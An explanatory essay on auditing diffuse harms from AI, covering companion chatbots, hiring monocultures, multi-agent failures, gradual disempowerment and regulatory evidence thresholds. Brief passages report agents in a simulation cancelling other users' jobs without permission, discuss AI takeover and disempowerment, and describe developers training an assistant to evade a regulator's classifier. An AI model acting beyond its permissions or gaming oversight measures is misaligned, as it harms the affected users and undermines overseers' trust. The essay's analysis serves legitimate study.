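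The associations were small. The path from intensive use through less time with people to lower well-being had a standardised size of about −0.02. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order of events is unclear. People who feel low may withdraw from friends first and then turn to a chatbot. In addition, 62.9% of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for differences they had measured, but this can't show what happened to the people who didn't return.

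### Why trials and observational studies disagree

The trial by Guingrich and Graziano reported no harm and the Character.AI study reported some, but self-selection alone could explain the difference. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and half of the lonely people become heavy users but only a tenth of the others do. Then 68% of heavy users are lonely, compared with 19% of everyone else, even if the chatbot has no effect. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes much of this bias, but not the part that comes from later events, such as a bereavement.

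But the trials could be missing a real harm. Their participants used a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day because researchers paid them to, while many Character.AI users had sought out the product and used it for more than a year. If harm comes from replacing friends with a chatbot, ten minutes a day is probably too little to cause it. A trial average could also hide serious harm to a few people.

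The studies also measure different outcomes. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a Harvard Business School review, describes an experiment in which companions relieved loneliness after each session over a week, but the benefit didn't build up. A product could therefore make people feel better every evening without making them less lonely by the end of the year. De Freitas adds that the two strongest studies of whether companions replace human contact, a four-week trial and a 12-month panel, both lacked a comparison group without AI.

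The trials are better evidence about what a particular design does in a month, and the observational studies are a reason to worry about heavy use over a year. Neither can settle whether heavy use causes lasting harm. A year-long holdout among existing users could settle it, for example if a random half of them got a version that encourages breaks and time with friends. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 people in each group, or about 2,300 after adjusting for starting scores, if those have a correlation of 0.8 with final scores. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the Character.AI study, the researchers would have to recruit about 6,100 per group. Recruiting that many is expensive for a university but routine for a company with millions of users.

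### Multiple tests and false alarms

An auditor who measures enough outcomes will find an apparent effect by chance. If a product has no effect on any of 20 unrelated outcomes, and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. At that level, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 4,400 people per group instead of 2,300.

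Guingrich and Graziano used a slightly less severe method, the *Holm correction*, for their correlation tests. The researcher ranks the *p*-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that is looser than the one before. With five tests, the limits are 1%, 1.25%, 1.67%, 2.5% and 5%. If the *p*-values are 0.4%, 1.2%, 3%, 4% and 20%, the first two pass and the third fails, so the researcher stops and the last two fail as well. Without a correction, four of the five would have counted as findings. Kirk and colleagues instead controlled the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false. That suits an early search for possible harms, when missing one may be worse than following up a few false leads.

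Checking the same test repeatedly also makes false findings more likely. An auditor who looks at the data five times during a trial, and stops as soon as the result is significant at 5%, has about a 14% chance of a false finding. CUSUM charts allow for continual checking, but 100 weekly charts that each give a false alarm every 465 weeks on average will together give about 11 a year. Staff who have investigated that many false alarms may not take a real one seriously.

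The better way to handle false alarms is to keep the charts sensitive and treat an alarm only as a reason to draw a larger sample and test that one measure again. Raising every threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would delay the real ones. If the second test has a 5% false-positive rate, about one false alarm will remain every two years. The second test must be large enough to have good power, or it will miss real changes. It must also use new conversations, because the ones that set off the alarm would show a rise even if it was only chance.

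## Auditing harms that no single AI system causes

A holdout group can show what one company's product does to its users. It works less well when several companies' products cause harm together, because each company can withdraw only its own. Each product may correctly pass its own audit even though the people who use all of them end up worse off.

The economist Alfred Kahn described the general problem in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which was the only reliable way in and out of the city in bad weather. In good weather people drove, flew or took the bus, so the railway lost money and ended its passenger service. Each traveller had made a sensible choice about one trip, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to keep the railway. Kahn thought that together they might have paid enough to save it.

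Kahn's travellers mostly harmed themselves, but in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a case where people harm others. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of every one of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. After all the presses, every victim is in agony, yet no victim would have noticed if any one torturer had stayed at home. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do great harm, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 that such cases may be impossible. He argued that if a thousand presses take someone from comfort to agony, at least one press must make a difference that the victim would notice. On either view, an auditor who tests one press and finds no effect has learned very little about the combined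 effect of all thousand.

### Six apps under the limit

Suppose teenagers can safely spend up to 60 minutes a day with companion chatbots, but lose sleep if they spend longer. A regulator limits each app to an average of 20 minutes a day per user. Six companies keep their averages to 15 minutes, and some teenagers use all six apps.

| What the auditor examines | Minutes a day | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
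| One app | 15 | 20 | Pass |
| All six apps | 90 | 60 | Fail |
| The five that remain if one company withdraws | 75 | 60 | Fail |
| The four that remain if two companies withdraw | 60 | 60 | Pass |

If the damage starts at 60 minutes, each of the six companies could run a perfect holdout and honestly report no effect on these teenagers, who would still spend 75 minutes on the other apps. The harm would show up only if two companies withdrew their apps from the same people at the same time, which competitors have little reason to arrange.

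Real effects are rarely so abrupt. If sleep got steadily worse with every extra minute, each holdout could detect a small part of the loss, provided the holdout was large enough and its members didn't just spend more time on the other apps. A stricter limit on each app would help only until more apps were added. At 10 minutes each, six apps would total 60 minutes, which is the safe level, and a seventh would exceed it.

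### The same applicants rejected everywhere

The best evidence of this problem in real AI systems comes from hiring. An *algorithmic monoculture* exists when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers. Pymetrics screens applicants with online games. For each position, it trains a model on how the employer's current staff play the games, and the model determines which applicants to recommend. Hiring managers are unlikely to consider anyone the model doesn't recommend. Pymetrics reuses a person's results for 330 days, so one bad session can hurt an applicant's chances with several employers.

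On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If their decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment were no more correlated than chance would predict. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ, so two employers who judged them separately and well would often reject the same people. Some of the overlap at pymetrics may therefore reflect real differences in suitability, and the data can't show how well anyone would have done the job.

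When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and in a more realistic simulation, applicants had to try 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

Even when firms use different AI suppliers, some applicants may still be rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm. If the firms' preferences had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%.

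The newest measurements suggest that the overlap grows as models improve. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing the applicant whose skills and education fitted the vacancy. It also raised the share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%, and that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age. Age accounted for most of the inequality, since eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants. A developer that tested only its own model would have found that it chose applicants better and had a modest age bias, but could not have known that competitors' models had acquired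 the same bias. The models were fairly small, so the figures may differ for the strongest ones.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a good objection to the worry about firms sharing one algorithm. Sharing an algorithm changes who misses out on a job, but not how many people do. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, whether the firms share one algorithm or use 90. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless in either case. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when there is only one algorithm to inspect. They are more concerned that information is lost when one algorithm replaces many, because varied judgements can correct one another's mistakes.

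An auditor who counted every rejection as a job lost to AI would badly overstate the number of jobs lost. But people look for work more than once, and a shared ranking could leave the same people at the bottom each time. Two years out of work are probably worse for one person than one year each is for two people. An auditor should therefore track how long rejected applicants stay unemployed, as well as how many rejections they get.

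### Agents that work well alone

AI agents that act for different people can also produce a bad result together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four settings in which people share something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. They compared a single agent that served everybody with teams in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send one another messages. Current models could easily handle each request alone. Results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings were:

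| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a shared agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often.

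The causes varied. With the computing budget, no agent took charge of setting priorities, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With group orders, the agent placing the order was almost always sent the request but often paid before receiving it. More communication didn't always help, since Opus 5 agents in the clinic did better when they could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes.

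Counting violations would have been misleading. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, though the people whose jobs were cancelled would still have had good reason to complain.

Some remedies were simple. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers. Success rose from 71% to 95%, higher than with the shared agent. For group orders, they blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when they just ran them again. The operator of the shared ordering system would have to add that block, and an audit of one person's agent would give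 the operator no reason to do so. The researchers built their scenarios around conflicting requests, so the results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

Another experiment shows why testing agents one at a time can fail. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Every agent saw the same record and a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the researchers assigned them to groups. With a model called Sol, 160 of 216 requests went to one option when groups had a common number and 158 when they had different numbers, so the agents looked almost the same on average. Yet groups with a common number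 completed an average of 5.12 jobs, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human work.
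3. If AI does most of that work, people lose influence of both sorts.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful conduct, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems spread from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events.

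This can happen without any AI seeking power or any company breaking a rule. A firm that replaces its staff with something cheaper makes the same sort of choice as Kahn's travellers. The obvious remedies may also move the problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI companies and support people who no longer earn wages, those people depend more on the state just as it depends less on them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, replies that people would still own the capital, so they would receive the income even if nobody earned a wage. Power might end up with a small elite, but that differs from humanity as a whole losing power. It also questions why the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if honest AI advisers were warning them. If the advisers weren't honest, the main problem would be the more familiar one of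 misaligned AI. A slow process would also leave time to respond as problems appear.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the conflict and organised resistance that have redirected earlier technologies.

The point about ownership persuasively answers the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people who own almost nothing. The argument that there will be time to respond depends on someone measuring the change. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the share of popular culture it produces. They acknowledge that there is no outside reference point for judging how well many systems serve people. These measures also can't distinguish AI that helps people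 from AI that replaces them, since a legislator who uses AI to understand a complicated bill may gain influence rather than lose it.

An auditor can record current figures as a fixed baseline. Labour's share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see, though its cause would not be easy to identify. Sharma and colleagues suggest watching an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it. If the AI's output doesn't reflect its users' values, important work could drift from those values before AI replaces anyone.

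### Why individual rights miss these harms

European law mostly relies on people to challenge AI that infringes their own rights. Smuha's knowledge gap and threshold problems explain why many never do. *Beyond the individual* adds what she calls the egocentrism problem, in which people accept a practice because they benefit from it, even though it harms others. A user who gives an app their data for a discount may help it target people who never consented. The user's consent also makes it harder for a third party to object on the user's behalf.

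Responsibility is also hard to trace when several firms supply parts of one AI system, several employees shape how an organisation uses it, or many organisations use it at once. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that developers have little incentive to install safeguards voluntarily, because they don't bear the consequences of harm spread across society.

Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies. Environmental law requires public impact assessments before large projects and lets anyone comment on them. An independent agency publishes data on the state of the environment. People also don't have to show personal harm to obtain official information or to challenge some public decisions in court. In the example of the six apps, no teenager could prove which one had caused their lost sleep, but a public agency could publish the total loss. Smuha concedes that damage to something like the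 rule of law is harder to measure than pollution.

### Who can see the total

The auditor has to know how far the apps' users overlap, which adding up the companies' reports doesn't show. If each of the six apps has 10 million users who spend an average of 15 minutes on it, the reports would look the same whether 60 million people each use one app and stay well within the safe level or 10 million people use all six and exceed it.

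| Source of data | What it can reveal | Does it reach beyond one company? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher access under Article 40 | Internal data from the largest online services in the EU | Only if researchers obtain data from several |
| Common usage reports | Every user of each participating company | Yes, but overlap needs a separate check |
| Population panel | One person's use of every product, and their health | Yes, but the sample is too small for rare harms |
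| Evaluators inside a company | Unreleased models and internal records | Each agreement covers one company |

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The process has started slowly. The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025, and national regulators began assessing applications that October, according to Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Tech Policy Press notes that researchers can get access only to study "systemic risk", a term that scholars are still trying to define.

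The law now partly covers AI chatbots. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. They might therefore not cover a lonely user's conversation that involves no web search.

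Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider similar access to hiring algorithms. They could do their study only because pymetrics volunteered its data without a right to veto the results, and they worry that the findings will discourage other companies from doing the same.

*Common usage reports* would require AI companies to count the same things in the same way. At present, a company can publish an estimate of how many users show signs of distress, using its own definition. To make their figures comparable, companies would need to use the same age groups, dates and subjects, and test their classifiers on the same conversations. They could then release only their totals, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. Asking a random sample of users which other assistants they use would give a rough measure of how much the companies' users overlap.

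In hiring, the auditor needs a record of each application that gives the position, model version, date and decision, with a code in place of the applicant's name. With the codes, the auditor can find people whom every employer rejected. The positions matter because totals can hide discrimination. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the 80% rule of thumb. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about one in ten failed the 80% rule for Black applicants, and about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants had gone to those positions.

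A *population panel* follows a random sample of people, including some who use no AI, and records everything they use. A panel of 10,000 teenagers could estimate the share who exceed 60 minutes to within about one percentage point. But it would include only seven people with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week if the rate were 0.07%, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT's users. For rare harms, the auditor needs company records and can use the panel to show how much the companies' users overlap. Existing surveys can sometimes replace a panel. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that US agencies could use the Current Population Survey to watch for longer job searches where privacy rules prevent them from linking applications.

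Evaluators inside a company can see things that outsiders can't. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations work within agreed limits and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

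METR works inside both companies, so it is unusually well placed to notice a weakness that their models share. It would probably need both companies' permission to combine confidential findings in a joint report. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but bank supervisors also need system-wide tests to find risks that banks share.

### Dividing responsibility

Once an auditor has measured the total harm, somebody has to decide who should reduce it. The simplest rule is to divide responsibility in proportion to exposure. The California Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not show which of many manufacturers had made it, and the court allowed her to seek damages from several of them in proportion to their share of the market. Dividing responsibility this way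 works well when the products are nearly identical, as the DES pills were. It would be less fair to apps that work differently, for example if one sent notifications at midnight and another shut down at nine.

Another rule is to charge each company for the difference it makes, but in the example every company's holdout shows no difference, so nobody would pay. Game theorists avoid this problem with the *Shapley value*, which averages what each company adds over every order in which the companies could have arrived. In any order, the first four apps bring the total to 60 minutes and do no harm, and the fifth takes it over the limit. Each of the six companies is equally likely to come fifth, so each bears a sixth of the responsibility. If the apps differed, a more harmful one would get a larger share, but the auditor would have to estimate the harm from every combination of apps. There are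 64 combinations with six apps and more than a million with twenty.

It is often more practical to give the task to whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, even if others contributed as much. The operator of a shared ordering system can make every agent read its messages before paying. A hiring company such as pymetrics could let applicants retake its games sooner, which would help them with every employer that uses them. Whoever does this work need not pay for all of it, since employers or app makers could share the cost in proportion to their use.

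Regulators also have to be careful about exempting small companies. If 50 companion apps had 2 million monthly users each in the EU, they would have 100 million between them, but none would reach the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Regulators could keep exempting small companies from expensive audits but still require every app to report its usage, so that they would know when many small apps together had become a large source of exposure.

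## Deciding when evidence of a diffuse harm justifies action

An auditor who has measured a gradual harm and worked out who could reduce it still has to persuade somebody to act. There are good reasons to make that difficult. Estimates can be wrong, and an official who can punish someone based on an estimate alone can misuse that power.

### The case for clear rules

Drivers know the speed limit before they set out, a radar gun can prove that somebody broke it, and the driver can challenge the reading in court. If drivers were simply ordered to drive sensibly, nearly everything would depend on the police officer's opinion.

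Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice from 1986 to 2016, made the general argument for clear rules in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). People want to see that others in their position got the same treatment, and a clear rule shows this better than a judgement made "on balance". They also need to know what the law requires. Scalia recalls the story that the emperor Nero posted his edicts so high on columns that people could hardly read them. A rule also restrains the judge who announces it, because the judge has to follow it in later cases even when the result is unwelcome. It makes courage easier too, since a judge can point to an established rule when freeing a hated defendant. A moderator who has to leave up a lawful but widely hated post is in a similar position.

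Scalia accepted discretion where nobody can write a general rule, as is often the case with slow harms. Lawson and Calabresi (2014) argue in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law* that the US Constitution relies on flexible standards more than Scalia's view suggests. The Fourth Amendment, for example, bans "unreasonable" searches without listing them.

The case for rules is strongest when the supposed harm comes from speech. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Scalia, writing for the majority, held that a state restricting speech bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof isn't enough. California's studies were mostly correlations, and the effects they found were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more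 likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert had admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects. Scalia added that Americans had earlier blamed dime novels, films, radio dramas and comic books for corrupting the young.

Later evidence mostly supports the Court's scepticism. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples, totalling about 21,000 young people followed over time. The correlation between violent games and later aggression was 0.059. If half of all children played such games, about 53% of players would be more aggressive than average, compared with 47% of the others. In the studies with the best methods, the correlation was 0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation was also slightly smaller in studies that followed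 children for longer, whereas a harm that builds up should produce a larger one.

Some psychologists still think violent video games are harmful. Brad Bushman told Scientific American that they make players numb to aggression, and a 2025 reanalysis reported a link in data that had originally shown none, after recoding how violent the games were. But *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) found no link among 1,004 British teenagers. Przybylski and Weinstein fixed their analysis in advance, used official ratings of the games, and asked carers about the teenagers' behaviour. A large effect now seems very unlikely. A very small one is harder to rule out, and researchers disagree about when it would matter. Drummond and colleagues treated correlations below 0.10 as too small to matter, while one of their reviewers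 wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another about 0.2.

### The case against waiting for proof

Leaded petrol is the best example on the other side. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol gradually, although nobody could trace a particular child's illness to exhaust fumes. The manufacturers of lead additives sued, but in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that an agency that has to wait for certainty can only react to harm, not prevent it. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The order was only partly responsible, because new cars that needed unleaded petrol also contributed, but waiting years longer to act would have left more children exposed.

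Li and colleagues similarly argue that uncertainty about a slow harm from AI should lead to a suitable study rather than automatically lowering the harm's priority. In *Brown*, Justice Samuel Alito considered California's law invalid because it was too imprecise, but he warned that a new technology's effects on society may become apparent only with time.

People who want overseers to act earlier can answer the worry about abuse by pointing to safeguards. In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis argued that officials will always need some discretion, and that the solution is to limit it, make them explain how they use it, and have someone else check it. Judge Wright likewise expected courts to examine an agency's evidence and reasoning closely. Li and colleagues add limits on monitoring, such as collecting little data, asking for consent and deleting records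 promptly, because searching private conversations for harmful patterns could itself cause harm.

These safeguards seem adequate for a decision about petrol, where Congress had authorised the EPA to act on a danger to health and the decision didn't restrict anyone's opinions. They are less reassuring when an official decides which lawful ideas people may encounter. An overseer can avoid much of this problem by acting on a product's design. For example, turning off a notification at midnight doesn't restrict any opinion, though companies may still argue in court that some design choices are protected speech.

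### Working out whether to act or wait

Four estimates are enough for a first decision: the chance that the effect is real, the total harm if it is, the downsides of each response, and the value of waiting for better data.

Suppose an assistant with 50 million users sends a friendly message to anyone who hasn't opened it for a day. An overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that these messages make 0.1% of users seriously dependent each year. That would be 50,000 people a year if the effect is real, or 15,000 on average after allowing for the chance that it isn't. Many users like the messages, and the overseer judges that losing them for a year would be as bad as 20,000 cases of dependence. Over three years, the expected cost of each option, measured in cases, is:

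- Leave the messages on: 30% × 150,000 = 45,000
- Remove them now: 3 × 20,000 = 60,000
- Run a holdout for a year, and remove them only if it finds an effect: 32,000

The last figure assumes a test with the usual 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm. The messages stay on during the first year, which adds an expected 15,000 cases. If the effect is real, the next two years add 40,000 cases if the test detects it and 100,000 if it doesn't, or 52,000 on average. If there is no effect, a false alarm adds 40,000 cases one time in 20, or 2,000 on average. The expected total is 15,000 + (30% × 52,000) + (70% × 2,000) = 32,000 cases. The better data are therefore worth 13,000 cases, minus the cost of the study.

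If 1% of users would become dependent anyway, the test needs about 163,000 people in each group, and the groups together make up less than 1% of all users. If the effect is real, the group that keeps getting messages will include about 163 extra cases. Participants should know they are in a study and be able to leave it.

The best choice depends on how likely the effect is:

| Chance that the effect is real | Leave on | Remove now | Holdout first |
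|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3,000 | 60,000 | 4,000 |
| 30% | 45,000 | 60,000 | 32,000 |
| 70% | 105,000 | 60,000 | 72,000 |

One objection is that nobody knows whether the chance is 30%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts rapid AI progress, says that the lack of a sound estimate can't justify acting as though the risk were zero. It compares this reasoning to that of people who, in early 2020, dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

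Both sides have a point, but deciding whether to act on a gradual harm often doesn't require a precise probability. In this example, the holdout is the best option at any probability between about 4% and 58%, so two experts whose estimates differ tenfold could agree to run it. Better estimates are also possible, since companies have already launched many similar features and could publish what happened.

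In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski warns that risk regulation struggles with harms that are hard to quantify, and that it can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. Valuing the messages at 20,000 cases a year, as this example does, is a policy decision. If the overseer valued them at 5,000 instead, the loss would be 15,000 from removing them now and about 24,000 from a holdout, so immediate removal would be best. Somebody accountable to the public should choose that figure, publish it and explain it.

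Waiting also does more damage when a harm spreads fast or can't be undone. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends judging urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene, and consequences by their reach, duration and reversibility. A year-long holdout makes sense for a habit that people can break, but not for one that does lasting harm to children.

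### Stronger responses need stronger evidence

Besides leaving the messages on or removing them, the overseer could, for example, require the company to send them only to users who ask for them. If that prevented 60% of the harm and lost a quarter of the benefit, the expected loss in the first year would fall from 15,000 to 11,000. The holdout could still run during that year, provided a random group of consenting users kept the old setting for comparison.

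Li and colleagues favour this approach, in which overseers test reversible safeguards while the evidence develops and reserve more restrictive measures for stronger evidence. They also want the remedy to fit the cause. For example, an assistant that keeps repeating a mistaken assumption about a user could ask the user to correct it, while limiting conversation length might not help.

A workable scale for an AI product might look like this:

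| Response | Evidence that should be enough | Who may appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the measure | A plausible route to harm, and a measure that independent raters can reproduce | The company, over accuracy or trade secrets |
| Require a trial | A sustained rise above the baseline, or a link between use and harm in several studies | The company, over cost or design |
| Change a default | Expected benefit above expected cost, with at least one comparison that supports a causal effect | The company, and users who relied on the old setting |
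| Limit a feature | A randomised trial showing harm above a threshold set in advance, checked by a second team | The company and affected users, to an independent tribunal |
| Halt a release | Strong evidence of large harm, or weaker evidence if the harm would be severe and irreversible | The company, at an urgent hearing, with the halt expiring unless the overseer renews it |

People who may be harmed should also be able to appeal when the overseer decides not to act. If only companies can appeal, the tribunal will correct unnecessary restrictions but never see the harms the overseer wrongly ignored. Li and colleagues suggest letting users report a sequence of conversations without having to identify one offending sentence. Appeals should accept the same kind of evidence.

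In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons to demand more justification for a government measure. The measure may come before anyone has demonstrated harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking through emergency powers. All three could apply to an emergency order that keeps a model off the market because criminals might misuse it. Only the first applies to requiring the company to change the friendly messages, since the company chose to send them and a regulator could act under an ordinary statute.

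An overseer should prepare mild responses before it needs a drastic one. Otherwise, it may have to choose between doing nothing and doing far too much, as Romania's Constitutional Court did in 2024.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Suppose a regulator tells a developer that no more than 1% of its assistant's sampled conversations may discourage users from seeing friends. The developer can meet that limit by making the assistant behave better or by training it to avoid the phrases that the regulator's classifier detects. *Goodhart's law* holds that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to improve their score on it. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tended to break down when officials used them to control the money supply.

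A developer can weaken a measure without meaning to cheat. If each test score has a random error of 2 points, and the developer tests 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be nearly 4 points too high on average.

A cluster of results just inside a limit is one sign of trouble. After the English health service told hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, many patients left the department in the last few minutes before the deadline. Some of this was probably gaming, but the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later estimated that the target reduced deaths among affected patients by about 14%. A cluster shows that people are responding to the target, but finding out whether the response helps requires a separate measure of health.

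A widening gap between scores on published and withheld questions is better evidence. If an assistant's score rises from 80% to 95% on published questions, but only from 80% to 82% on withheld questions of the same difficulty, most of the improvement is limited to the published ones.

Withheld questions help, but they become less useful over time because the developer learns a little about their content from each result. The overseer can slow this by limiting attempts and reporting only whether the model passed. It can also rotate measures, drawing a few at random each year from a larger set, so that improving all of them becomes easier than guessing which ones will count. Some withheld questions still have to stay the same to provide a baseline. An independent survey of users is harder to manipulate than withheld questions or rotating measures, but it is slow and expensive.

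An overseer can keep its test questions secret without hiding the rules from companies. It can publish its definition of the harm, the threshold and the consequences of failing, just as exam boards publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret. Once it retires old questions, it can release them so that companies can check whether they were fair.

### Dividing the budget between catastrophes and gradual harm

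An overseer with a fixed budget must also decide how much to spend on rare catastrophes. The standard advice is to spend in proportion to expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes this advice to ISO 31000, an international risk management standard. Spending this way is a reasonable start, provided the overseer also considers how much of each harm its work could prevent.

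Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over five years. Even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave five of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with precautions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
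| Concentration of power | 11% |

The last three would mostly develop gradually, so a budget that treats "catastrophic" and "gradual" as opposites would misclassify them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) makes a similar point with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between *decisive* risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and *accumulative* risks, in which economic and social damage builds up until institutions fail.

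The percentages are opinions, and the definition of "catastrophe" included either a million deaths or any financial loss above $100 billion. The ranking of harms also depends on the question. Reliance on AI came eighth when all the experts chose their three main concerns, but 20th when specialists rated severity.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more money into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a tool people can keep under control. In their 2026 essay, they argue that keeping a dangerous model off the market gains only a few months, because openly available models soon match it. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power grids find their own security flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that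 this requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly.

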